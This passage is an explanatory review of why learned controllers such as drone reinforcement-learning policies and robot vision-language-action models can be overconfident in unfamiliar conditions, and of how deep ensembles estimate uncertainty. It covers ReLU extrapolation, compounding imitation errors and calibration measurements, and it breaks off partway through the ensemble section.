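# Uncertainty of learned controllers far outside their training conditions, and ensembles as a remedy

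## Learned controllers, unfamiliar conditions and overconfidence

A learned controller is a neural network, or a system built around one, that chooses actions for a machine or a process such as a drone, a robot arm or a video-streaming client. A training procedure adjusts the network's parameters until its actions work well in a simulator or on recorded data. The network still outputs an action in conditions very unlike those it was trained on, but a badly wrong action often looks no different from a good one. A common remedy is an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, whose disagreement serves as a warning. Researchers use the words "unfamiliar", "uncertain" and "confident" in more than one sense, so judging this remedy requires some care with them.

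### The control loop and its learned parts

Al Tasim and Sun (2026), in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, simulated a 2.59 kg four-rotor drone that has to follow a set path through turbulent wind. A conventional controller runs a hundred times a second and tilts the drone back towards the path whenever it drifts off. A neural network adds a correction. At each update, it receives an observation of 23 numbers, including the drone's altitude, velocity, orientation and distance from the path, and a wind estimate that a second network computes from the drone's motion. It outputs an action of four numbers, one change in thrust and three in torque.

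Al Tasim and Sun trained the network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. The reward at each simulated step fell with distance from the path and with control effort, and a crash subtracted 100 points. Over about three million steps, the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusted the network to make actions that raised the total reward more likely. In the level flights used as the example here, the mean wind at a reference height of ten metres was always between 3 and 12 metres per second (m/s).

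Training can produce three different parts of a controller:

- A policy maps an observation to an action.
- A value function estimates the total future reward from a state, or from a state and an action.
- A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action.

Suppose a drone hovers one metre left of its path. The policy outputs a push to the right. The value function outputs one number for the rewards over the rest of the flight, perhaps −30. The dynamics model outputs the drone's position at the next update, perhaps 0.98 m left of the path. The value of a state s is v(s) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ | s₀ = s], in notation close to that of *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018). This is the average, over possible futures, of the total of the rewards rₜ, with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

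Learned controllers use different components in operation. PPO trains a value function alongside the policy, but only the policy is needed after training. A deep Q-network (DQN) has no separate policy. It outputs a value for each available action, and the controller takes the action with the highest value. A planner uses a dynamics model to predict the results of several candidate action sequences and picks the best one. A controller's uncertainty can therefore be about an action, a value or a physical prediction, and evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the others.

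### What counts as unfamiliar

The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the training data. A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is absent from the training distribution or very unlikely under it. Each researcher decides how unlikely it must be. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) found no generally agreed definition of OOD. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the field often uses "out-of-distribution detection" and "anomaly detection" interchangeably and defines them in ways that seem to conflict.

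Part of the confusion arises because the label covers two questions. One is whether the conditions of use differ as a whole from those of training. The other is where a particular trained model predicts well, which Sinha and colleagues call its domain of competence. This domain may not match the training range. The policy may handle a wind of 12.5 m/s well, even though it is outside the quadrotor's training range. At 11 m/s, which is inside the range, the policy may handle a rare combination of gust and sharp turn badly because training included only a few examples.

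It also matters what has changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, split one turn of the control loop into factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Here s is the true state, o the observation, a the action, s′ the next state and r the reward. Each factor on the right is the probability of one of these variables given the earlier ones, and p(s) is the distribution of an episode's starting state. A distributional shift is a change in at least one factor.

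In an observation shift, p(o | s) changes. For example, a sensor can drift, so that the same true position produces a different reading. In a dynamics shift, p(s′ | s, a) changes. The same command from the same state can lead to a different result because the wind is stronger or a motor has worn. A task shift changes the starting situation or the reward, as when an operator launches the drone from a moving boat or begins to value speed over accuracy. The remaining factor, p(a | s, o), describes how the policy is executed. It changes if an engineer rounds the network's numbers to fit it on a small chip.

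Al Tasim and Sun created an observation shift while testing how much the wind estimate contributed. They ran the trained policy with its two wind inputs set to zero, and the average tracking error over the training range of winds rose from 0.68 m to 0.99 m. They call this increase a conservative measure of the estimate's value, which is doubtful. A zero in those inputs is a false reading of calm air, not a missing reading, and training would rarely have paired it with the drift of a strong wind. A policy trained without wind inputs might have had an error below 0.99 m.

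Some shifts do not show up in the observations at first. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but someone has mirrored the camera, so the camera still shows "left" 70% of the time. A detector that watches only the images cannot detect the change until the agent moves and the picture moves the wrong way. None of the earlier studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for comparison had tested a change in the observation mechanism or in the policy's execution, so a claim of robustness to distributional shift usually covers only the one or two kinds of shift that a study tested.

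"Extreme" also has two meanings. In the simpler one, a variable goes beyond its range. Packer and colleagues defined this precisely for six simulated control tasks. In one of them, balancing a pendulum, training used lengths from 0.75 to 1.25, and the "extreme" version used 0.5 to 0.75 and 1.25 to 1.5. Averaged over the six tasks, PPO policies with a plain feed-forward network succeeded in 78% of episodes when training and test used the same fixed settings, 71% when both used the same varied range, and 48% when the test settings lay outside the training settings. Results varied widely across tasks. On a one-legged hopping robot, the three figures for PPO were 86%, 40% and 10%. With a different training algorithm, success at balancing a pole on a cart was still 94% outside the training settings. These extreme ranges begin exactly where the training range ends, so the results give little evidence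 of what happens when a variable reaches five times its usual value.

The other meaning is that the structure of the situation is new, although no single variable is unusually large. For example, a steady 8 m/s wind and a string of vortices can have the same average speed. In *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, Huang (2026) tried to separate the effects of the wind's structure from those of its strength. Huang trained 25 PPO policies, five for each of five kinds of air: still air, isolated gusts, random turbulence, turbulence with vortices and gust fronts, and wind fields from a detailed flow simulation. Each policy then hovered in every kind of wind. Performance changed remarkably little between familiar and unfamiliar winds, with no abrupt failures. Policies trained on isolated gusts, the artificial wind that takes the least computation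 to generate, ranked first in every test wind. The drones' reserve thrust limited their performance.

Huang's result counts against the assumption that new structure is always dangerous, but it shows little more than that. The task was hovering, and the simulator applied the wind at the drone's centre of mass, so a vortex could not push harder on one side than on the other. That uneven push is a large part of how a vortex differs from a gust.

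Unlike an image classifier, a controller also influences its later inputs through its actions. If a slightly wrong correction pushes the drone off its path, the next observation comes from a place that the policy seldom visited in training, where its correction may be worse. If each update enlarged the offset by 1%, an offset of 10 cm would exceed a metre after 232 updates, or 2.3 seconds. A drone can therefore reach unfamiliar states even in ordinary weather. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes the states a trained agent visits by following its policy, those it would reach only by acting differently, and those it cannot reach.

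### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and more data of the same kind do not reduce it. For example, in an 8 m/s wind the drone's sideways drift over one second might vary by about 0.3 m from one gust to the next. A thousand more flights at 8 m/s would measure that scatter more exactly but would not shrink it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more relevant data would reduce it. Suppose three models fit the training data equally well but predict average drifts of 1 m, 2 m and 4 m at 20 m/s. The spread between their predictions is epistemic, because a few flights at 20 m/s would show which is closest.

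The border between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what the controller measures. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce uncertainty that looked irreducible. For example, if a quadrotor's controller has no wind estimate, much of the drift is noise. With the estimate as an input, the controller can predict the drift caused by steady wind, and only the effect of gusts remains as noise.

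More data may not reduce epistemic uncertainty unless the data are relevant. Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition fails if "more data" means more of the same. Young's construction has two places, 0 and 1. All training data come from place 0, where every label is a fair coin flip. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixes the label at place 1 and affects nothing else. Samples from place 0 reveal nothing about that bit, however many are collected, so the uncertainty about place 1 stays at one bit, but a single sample from place 1 removes all of it.

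For the quadrotor, place 0 is the range of wind speeds from 3 to 12 m/s. A million more flights in that range may provide no information about an effect that begins at 18 m/s, such as a motor reaching its top speed. Real training data seldom have such a sharp cutoff, and Young also considers the case in which a small fraction η of the samples comes from the other place. Uncertainty then falls with more data, but the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/η. If one flight in ten thousand meets a wind that strong, collecting more ordinary flights is a very slow way to learn about its effect.

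*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual account of these two kinds of uncertainty contradicts itself, and proposes a replacement. The distinction is still useful for controllers because the two kinds call for different responses. Aleatoric uncertainty, such as that from gusts, calls for a safety margin, while epistemic uncertainty calls for more data from the conditions the controller lacks knowledge of or, in flight, for caution.

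### Confidence as a number

A model is overconfident when its stated or implied uncertainty is smaller than its errors. An example is a dynamics model whose predictions of a drone's position are supposed to be accurate to within 0.2 m but are regularly off by a metre. For models that output intervals, coverage measures this as the share of true outcomes that fall inside the intervals. If a model outputs a 90% interval for each of 100 flights, about 90 of the intervals should contain the true outcome. If only 60 do, coverage is 60% and the intervals are too narrow. Intervals can also have high coverage but be too wide to be useful, since an interval from minus a kilometre to plus a kilometre would contain nearly every outcome.

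Researchers usually report how well a detector spots abnormal situations as the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen abnormal case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. For example, suppose four normal flights score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two abnormal flights score 3.5 and 5. The abnormal flight scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs of one abnormal and one normal flight, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5.

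Multiplying all those scores by ten would leave the AUROC at 0.875, because AUROC measures ranking (whether a score puts cases in the right order) and not scale (whether it matches the size of the errors). The invented figures below show how much a score's performance on the two can differ.

| Wind (m/s) | Actual error (m) | Score A (m) | Score B (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
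| 12 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 1.5 |

Score A ranks the four flights correctly, but each score is a tenth of the actual error. Score B matches the average error of 1.5 m but does not show which flights had larger errors. An alarm that hands over control above some threshold could use score A if there is data for setting the threshold. A planner that used score A as the margin of error for keeping the drone clear of a wall would crash it.

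### Hard cases for the definitions

Al Tasim and Sun tested the policy trained at 3 to 12 m/s, unchanged, at 13, 14 and 15 m/s. Its tracking error averaged 1.30 m over 90 flights, compared with 5.19 m for the conventional controller on its own, and it did better in every flight. The learned policy reduced error by 75% beyond its training range, compared with 62% at 12 m/s, so it appears to improve as conditions become less familiar.

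When the wind rose from 12 to 15 m/s, the learned policy's error grew by about a quarter from 1.03 m, while the conventional controller's error grew from 2.74 m to 5.19 m. The conventional controller reacts only after the drone has drifted, and it may tilt the drone by no more than 35 degrees. Drag grows with the square of the wind speed, so the stronger wind adds roughly 56% to the force on a slow-moving drone. Past a certain wind speed, the permitted tilt can no longer balance that force. In the conventional controller's worst flight the error reached 47 m, against 3.8 m in the learned policy's worst flight. Had the conventional controller's error stayed at 2.74 m, the policy's advantage would have shrunk to about 53%. Al Tasim and Sun acknowledge this and describe their result as evidence of "graceful degradation, not of extrapolated mastery".

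Even the graceful degradation needs qualifying, because the test conditions were closer to the training conditions than the label "unfamiliar" implies. The network that estimates the wind was trained on a wider range than the policy, with mean winds of up to 20 m/s at flight altitude, so a key input probably stayed accurate. The quoted speeds are also for a height of ten metres, and wind gets stronger with altitude. In one flight that Al Tasim and Sun illustrate, a nominal 6 m/s became 9.6 m/s at the drone. At that ratio, the strongest wind in the policy's training, a nominal 12 m/s, would be 19.2 m/s at the drone, and the simulator caps the mean wind at 20 m/s. The ratio may not hold for every flight, but where it does, the "unfamiliar" flights met mean winds less than 1 m/s stronger than the strongest in the policy's training.

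A second quadrotor study, Vaidya and Keshavan's *Dynamics-Invariant Quadrotor Control using Scale-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports a larger jump beyond training conditions. Its policy trained in winds of up to 2 m/s and coped with up to 10 m/s in simulation. It too relies on an extra network, which infers the current conditions from the last 50 steps of flight. Tests on a real 39 g drone reached gusts of only 2.5 m/s, so the study shows the fivefold increase only in simulation.

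A controller can therefore be out of distribution without failing. If an uncertainty score had climbed steeply at 13 m/s, it would have correctly flagged the wind as new, but treating it as a forecast of a crash would have been a mistake. Neither study tested whether any measure of uncertainty matched the policy's errors, so they provide no evidence about overconfidence, and a controller that flies well in unfamiliar weather could still give no usable warning when it fails.

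A deterministic policy outputs one action for each observation, such as four numbers for thrust and torque, with no interval or probability whose coverage could be computed. The motors carry out those numbers at full strength whether they come from the middle of the training range or from far outside it, so the system treats every action as equally reliable. This is why the definition of overconfidence has to include uncertainty that a model only implies. A standard DQN has a similar limitation. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) notes that it outputs a single average value with no estimate of uncertainty. The same paper cites a proof that PPO policies built from a standard type of network (ReLU) give overconfident predictions for extreme inputs, so policies that output probabilities can be overconfident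 too.

If a tree stands in a drone's way and passing it on the left is exactly as good as passing it on the right, a well-trained policy may give each side a probability of 50%. The entropy, the usual measure of spread, is then one bit, the maximum for two options, even though the training data covers this situation and either choice is safe. In a snowstorm unlike anything in training, the same policy might give the left a probability of 99%, an entropy of 0.08 bits, with no good grounds for it. Someone who used entropy to measure the policy's ignorance would therefore intervene at the tree but not in the snowstorm.

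*Position* (2026), a paper on how to represent predictive uncertainty, quotes the view that the entropy of a network's output probabilities reliably captures only aleatoric uncertainty. For a policy, even that claim is too strong. The even split at the tree describes how the policy picks an action, not how randomly the world will respond. The spread of the action probabilities also depends partly on a training setting. Al Tasim and Sun, like many others, added a small entropy bonus to the training objective, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across actions.

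Disagreement between models can also be misleading in the tree example. Suppose the data rule out all but two models, one certain of "left" and the other certain of "right". *Position* (2025), which reviews definitions of uncertainty with language-model agents in mind, uses a case of this form to show how much the definitions differ. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it means disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it means the number of models the data have not yet ruled out, because only two remain. An ensemble measures disagreement, so at the tree it would report maximum uncertainty even though both of its members are right.

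## Why neural networks can stay confident far from their training data

A neural network produces an output for any list of numbers of the right length, even one unlike any training example. Near the training data, the examples largely determine that output. Further away, it depends on the network's structure and the weights that training happened to produce. For one very common type of network, mathematicians can prove that confidence rises steadily at great distances from the training data.

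### Scores that grow with distance

Many networks consist of layers of units. Each unit computes a number z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). As long as no unit switches between outputting zero and outputting z, the whole network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its outputs are an affine function of the input x, f(x) = Vx + a, with a fixed matrix V and fixed constants a. With a single input, the graph is a straight line. When a unit switches, V and a change, so the network as a whole is made up of affine pieces, each covering one region of the possible inputs.

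*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under certain conditions, multiplying almost any input x by a growing factor α makes a classifier's probability for one class approach 1. A policy that chooses among K actions has the same form, so the result applies to it under the same conditions. The policy computes a score fₖ for each action, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ).

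The result holds under three conditions. First, the network must be piecewise affine up to the softmax, as most networks with ReLU units are. Second, no region's matrix V may contain two identical rows, because the gap between two actions' scores could then stay the same however far the input moves. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Third, the inputs must be able to grow without limit.

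Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a ray from the origin that leaves a region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the score of action k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of V. For almost every x, one action has the largest vₖ·x, and its lead over every other action grows linearly with α. The softmax probability of that action is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−lead)), where the sum has one term for each other action. Every term shrinks to zero as α grows, so the probability approaches 1.

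Suppose the scores for "left" and "right" differ by 0.4t, where t is the size of the input relative to a typical training input. The table shows the probability of the higher-scoring action. Its last column is for a controller that outputs a motor command instead of choosing between actions. Designers often pass such a command through tanh to keep it between −1 and 1.

| Input size t | Score 0.4t | Softmax probability | Motor command tanh(0.4t) |
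|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.9997 | 1.00 |

A network that gives one action a slightly higher probability at t = 1 gives it a probability near 1 at t = 20, and a moderate command becomes full throttle. No data at t = 20 support either output; the network is extending a slope it learned from data elsewhere.

Dividing all scores by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax is a standard way to reduce overconfidence on familiar data, but it does not help here. With a temperature of 2, the probability still reaches 0.9997, though at t = 40.

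The theorem does not specify how far from the training data a network becomes overconfident. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and scaled up their pixel values until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three others. Those small image classifiers are outdated, and their distances do not carry over to a present-day controller, but the spread shows that no single distance is safe. Training the classifiers to give low confidence on noise raised the median factor for three of the four, in one case to about 3 × 10¹⁵, and left the fourth at 9.9.

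Clipping every input to its normal range may not prevent this overconfidence, even though the theorem needs unlimited inputs. In the same experiment, Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise images back to valid pixel values, and the normally trained classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of them.

Some networks fall outside the theorem. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only near a particular point, so far from all these points the scores level off and every class gets about the same probability. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size for each input, also keeps the scores bounded. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that this stops any probability from getting arbitrarily close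 to 1. Batch normalization, which rescales by statistics of the training data, does not. Confidence can still be high when scores are bounded. For example, if one score can exceed the other by up to 8 in a two-way choice, the probability can reach 0.9997. Transformers, the networks behind most large robot policies, normally include layer normalization or a close relative, so any overconfidence in them must have another cause.

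### Straight lines in a curved world

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its output along any direction eventually becomes a straight line, but it could in principle bend many times first. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that ReLU networks trained in the usual way straighten out almost immediately outside the training data. They fitted straight lines to the predictions of trained networks in that region, and the lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case. They also proved that the slope along any direction approaches a constant, with a deviation that shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance from the origin. The proof covers two-layer networks under idealized conditions, including infinite width and infinitely small training steps, while the experiments covered various depths and widths.

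Suppose the drag on a drone is 0.01v² newtons at a wind speed of v m/s, and a dynamics model learns this accurately up to 12 m/s. If the model then continues in a straight line with the slope it had at 12 m/s, it predicts 3.36 newtons at 20 m/s instead of the true 4.00, and 5.76 newtons at 30 m/s instead of 9.00. A planner that relied on this model would tilt the drone too little, and the error would grow with the wind speed. Training several models would reveal the error only if their straight lines diverged.

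A network can extrapolate a linear relationship correctly, but only if its training data are varied enough. Xu and colleagues proved that, under the same idealized conditions, a network learns a linear function everywhere if its training data extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors outside the training data were much larger when one input never varied in training or took values of only one sign. A network trained only on flights in a west wind might therefore be badly wrong about an east wind of ordinary strength.

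The same work suggests a partial remedy: building the known curve into the network or its inputs. If the drone's model receives v² as an input, drag becomes a linear function of that input, which the network can extend. This requires knowing the physics, and it corrects only the curves the designer thought of.

### Drift towards a constant

Growing scores are not the only pattern. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs often drift towards a fixed value as inputs become stranger. This value is close to the best guess that a network could make without seeing the input at all:

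f* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ)

Here the yᵢ are the N correct answers in the training data and L is the training loss. For a classifier, f* is the share of each class in the training data. For a network that minimizes squared error, f* is the average answer. For a network that outputs a mean and a spread, f* is the mean of all the answers and their large overall spread, so the prediction is appropriately uncertain.

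Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and two families of network. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate small model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the small model could do this, the closer the main network's outputs came to f*.

Training shapes each layer's weights to respond strongly to patterns in the training data. The internal signals from a strange image fit those patterns less well, so they shrink as they pass through the later layers. The constants that each layer adds then make up most of the output, and together they come close to f*.

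The pattern has exceptions. Images that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier moved its outputs away from the constant. One kind of speckled noise in photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimates age. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs moved its outputs toward the constant.

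The two results are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Hein and colleagues keep the input's direction fixed and increase its size without limit. Kang and colleagues mostly change its pattern, by blurring an image or replacing a photograph with a sketch, while pixel values stay in their usual range. Their theoretical analysis also has to limit the size of the inputs, because it uses a ReLU network without added constants in its hidden layers. Multiplying such a network's input by ten multiplies its output by ten, so a tenfold larger input would cancel the effect of a strange pattern that shrank the output to a tenth.

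Hein and colleagues' own measurements fit this account. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 0.46 on noise images with ordinary pixel values, compared with 0.99 on real digits. With a harder dataset of photographs, confidence fell less, from 0.95 to 0.83, and remained far above the 0.1 expected from a blind guess among ten classes.

For a drone, a wind reading five times the normal maximum resembles the growing-input case, and a camera image of a snowstorm resembles the changed-pattern case. But these comparisons are inferred from results on image and text classifiers. Kang and colleagues leave imitation learning and Q-learning, two common ways to train controllers, to future work.

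Drifting towards a constant output is safe only if that output leads to a safe action. In one of Kang and colleagues' tests, a network earned 1 point for choosing the correct class out of ten, lost 4 for choosing a wrong one and got 0 for abstaining. A random guess therefore scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average. When a network learned to predict the points for each option, its predictions on very noisy images drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it increasingly abstained. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

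Most policies resemble the ordinary classifier. A policy trained to copy human pilots with a squared-error loss would drift towards their average command. For a hovering drone, that might be close to zero and harmless. But if the pilots passed a tree equally often on the left and the right, their average command would be to fly straight at it. The policy would also output a single command with no spread, so nothing would indicate that it was a guess.

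### Choosing the highest estimate

Controllers that use a value function to choose actions also tend to overestimate the value of the action they choose, even if their estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that is too high. Suppose five actions are each worth exactly 10, and each estimate is independently either 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. A controller that takes the action with the highest estimate will nearly always choose one estimated at 12. The highest estimate is 8 only if all five are too low, which happens one time in 32. The estimate for the chosen action therefore averages 11.875, almost 2 points too high.

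Experience normally corrects this. The controller tries the overrated action and gets a lower reward than estimated, and training then lowers the estimate. Errors on actions it has never tried remain. If training uses only recorded data, the controller cannot test its estimates by trying actions, and the highest estimate may belong to an action that appears nowhere in the records. For example, suppose pilots used between 20% and 60% thrust, and the reward rose with thrust over that range. A value function that extended that trend in a straight line would give its highest estimate to 100% thrust, where it has no data.

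Training can then spread the error. The target for the value of an action a in state s is usually

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, γ the discount factor and Q the current estimate. With γ = 0.99, an untried action in s′ that is overrated by 5 points can raise the target for s by up to 4.95, even if the data cover s well. Planners are open to the same selection effect, since a search over thousands of action sequences tends to find those for which the dynamics model is wrongly optimistic.

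Designers of robot controllers treat this as a practical concern. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a policy towards actions to which the value function, or critic, assigns a higher value. To discourage "overconfident critic-driven collapse", the method adds a bonus for actions whose estimated value is spread over a wide range. Other methods subtract a penalty from uncertain value estimates.

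### From small errors to unfamiliar states

All these mechanisms require an unfamiliar input, which the control loop can produce even in ordinary weather, because each small error can move the drone further from the states in its training data.

The best-known mathematical account of this comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound that *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) states as

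J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the expected total cost of the learned policy π over T steps, J(π*) is the expert's, and ε is the learned policy's error rate in states that the expert visits. The cost of each step lies between 0 and 1. Because the bound assumes nothing about the policy's behaviour in other states, it must cover the worst case there.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for why the bound on a policy's expected loss grows with the square of the number of steps, T. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step, its first error occurs at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹. If it then fails completely, it incurs the maximum loss on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. Multiplying this probability by the resulting loss and summing over all t gives at most about T²ε, and never more than T.

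Suppose a policy errs once in a thousand steps and runs at 100 steps a second. If each error affected only one step, the expected loss would be 0.1 steps in a one-second flight and 1 step in a ten-second flight. If the first error is fatal, every step from then on is lost, and the expected loss is 4.9 steps in one second and 368 in ten, about 75 times as much for a flight ten times as long. A test on recordings of the expert would show 99.9% agreement in both cases, because the expert never flew into the states where the policy fails.

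*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can prevent the worst-case loss from growing with the square of the flight length T, even if it can query the expert during training. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) gives this loss as proportional to T²/N for N demonstrations, so keeping the same guarantee for flights twice as long would take four times as many demonstrations.

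These are worst cases, and many machines recover from mistakes more easily. In Al Tasim and Sun's quadrotor, the network only adds to the output of a conventional controller, so the drone can recover from one wrong correction. The quadratic bound describes systems that cannot recover, such as a robot arm that has knocked over the bottle it was supposed to pick up.

### Measured confidence in robot policies

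Recent measurements come mostly from vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot arm movements. OpenVLA, one of the most studied, divides each of seven movement dimensions into bins and outputs a probability for every bin. The probability of the chosen bin can be used directly as a measure of confidence.

In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tested whether this confidence predicts failure. In simulation, OpenVLA attempted ten household tasks from ten starting states each and succeeded in 58 of the 100 attempts. Godwin scored each attempt by the confidence of its least confident dimension, averaged over the steps so far. The AUROC for telling failures from successes was 0.449, which is within one standard error (roughly 0.06 for 42 failures and 58 successes) of the 0.5 expected by chance. The robot was if anything slightly more confident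 when it was going to fail, but the safer reading is that its confidence held no useful information about failure.

The tasks closely resembled those in OpenVLA's training, so distance from the data cannot explain this result. More likely, OpenVLA was confident because it had learned to predict the next movement in a demonstration, not whether the task would succeed. A robot that has already ruined the task can still be highly confident about its next movement, and may even be right about it. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, observed the effect on confidence in OpenVLA's simulated runs, where average confidence differed most between successful and failed attempts about halfway through, and the difference closed again towards the end.

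Calibration is also poor before the robot moves. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average gap of 0.21 between the confidence of a later OpenVLA version and its success rate. The gap fell to 0.09 once the attempt was under way. This measure does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

The clearest evidence for unfamiliar conditions comes from Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They studied π0.5, a policy that generates movements from random noise and outputs no probabilities, so its confidence is inferred from how closely several movements generated for the same scene agree. Lee and Har moved the objects away from their usual places and ran 500 attempts on each set of tasks. On one set, the policy succeeded 44% of the time, and the spread of its movements identified failures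 well, with an AUROC of 0.943. On another, it succeeded 21% of the time, and the spread identified failures no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.484.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe such a failure in *LIBERO-PRO*. They asked policies to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. Replacing the instruction with random letters left the movement almost unchanged. Zhou and colleagues did not measure confidence, but the robot made these movements just as it would have made correct ones.

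Neither growing scores nor drift towards a constant explains this behaviour very well. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the policies memorized movements and tied them to the general layout of the scene. If so, the overconfidence may have a simpler explanation. Training may have left some inputs with almost no influence on the output, and changing such an input would hardly lower the network's confidence, however unusual the new value is.

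Other policies do become less confident when something goes wrong. In *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025), a policy's confidence fell when a first grasp failed, and again when the scene changed partway through a task. When made to generate its outputs again, the policy also changed 61% of the least confident ones but only 15% of the most confident. The paper treats this difference as evidence of good calibration, but it shows only that the policy tends to repeat confident outputs, which could still be wrong, as when a robot keeps reaching for the same empty spot.

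## How an ensemble estimates uncertainty and reduces error

A single network can be confident without support from its training data, so engineers often train an ensemble of networks instead. They treat disagreement among the networks as an estimate of uncertainty, and they average the outputs to reduce error. These two uses are easy to confuse, but they rest on different mathematics, and one can work when the other fails.

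### The standard recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) describe the now-standard method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They train M networks, by default five, with the same architecture on the whole training set. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different random order.

For a numerical prediction, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². If the true value is y, training minimizes

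½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ²

This loss penalizes both overconfidence and excessive caution. If a prediction is wrong by 1 m, the loss is 10.9 for a predicted variance of 0.04 m², 0.5 for 1 m², and 1.6 for 25 m². A network therefore minimizes the loss by matching its variance to the squared errors it typically makes. It learns this match only where there are data, because far from them the variance is an extrapolation like any other output.

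The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of the members' predictions. Its mean and variance are

μ* = (1/M) Σ μₘ

σ*² = (1/M) Σ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ*²

and the variance can be rearranged as

σ*² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ*)²

The average of the members' variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The disagreement, which is the variance of the members' means, estimates epistemic uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits this split to Depeweg and colleagues (2018).

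In the invented example below, five dynamics models predict how far a drone drifts sideways in one second. Their training data stop at 12 m/s.

| Member | Mean at 8 m/s (m) | Variance at 8 m/s (m²) | Mean at 20 m/s (m) | Variance at 20 m/s (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.3 |

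At 8 m/s the ensemble predicts a drift of 1 m. The members' variances average 0.09 m² and the variance of their means is 0.004 m², so the total variance is 0.094 m². Disagreement between members makes up only 4% of that total, so the drone's drift is uncertain mainly because gusts vary.

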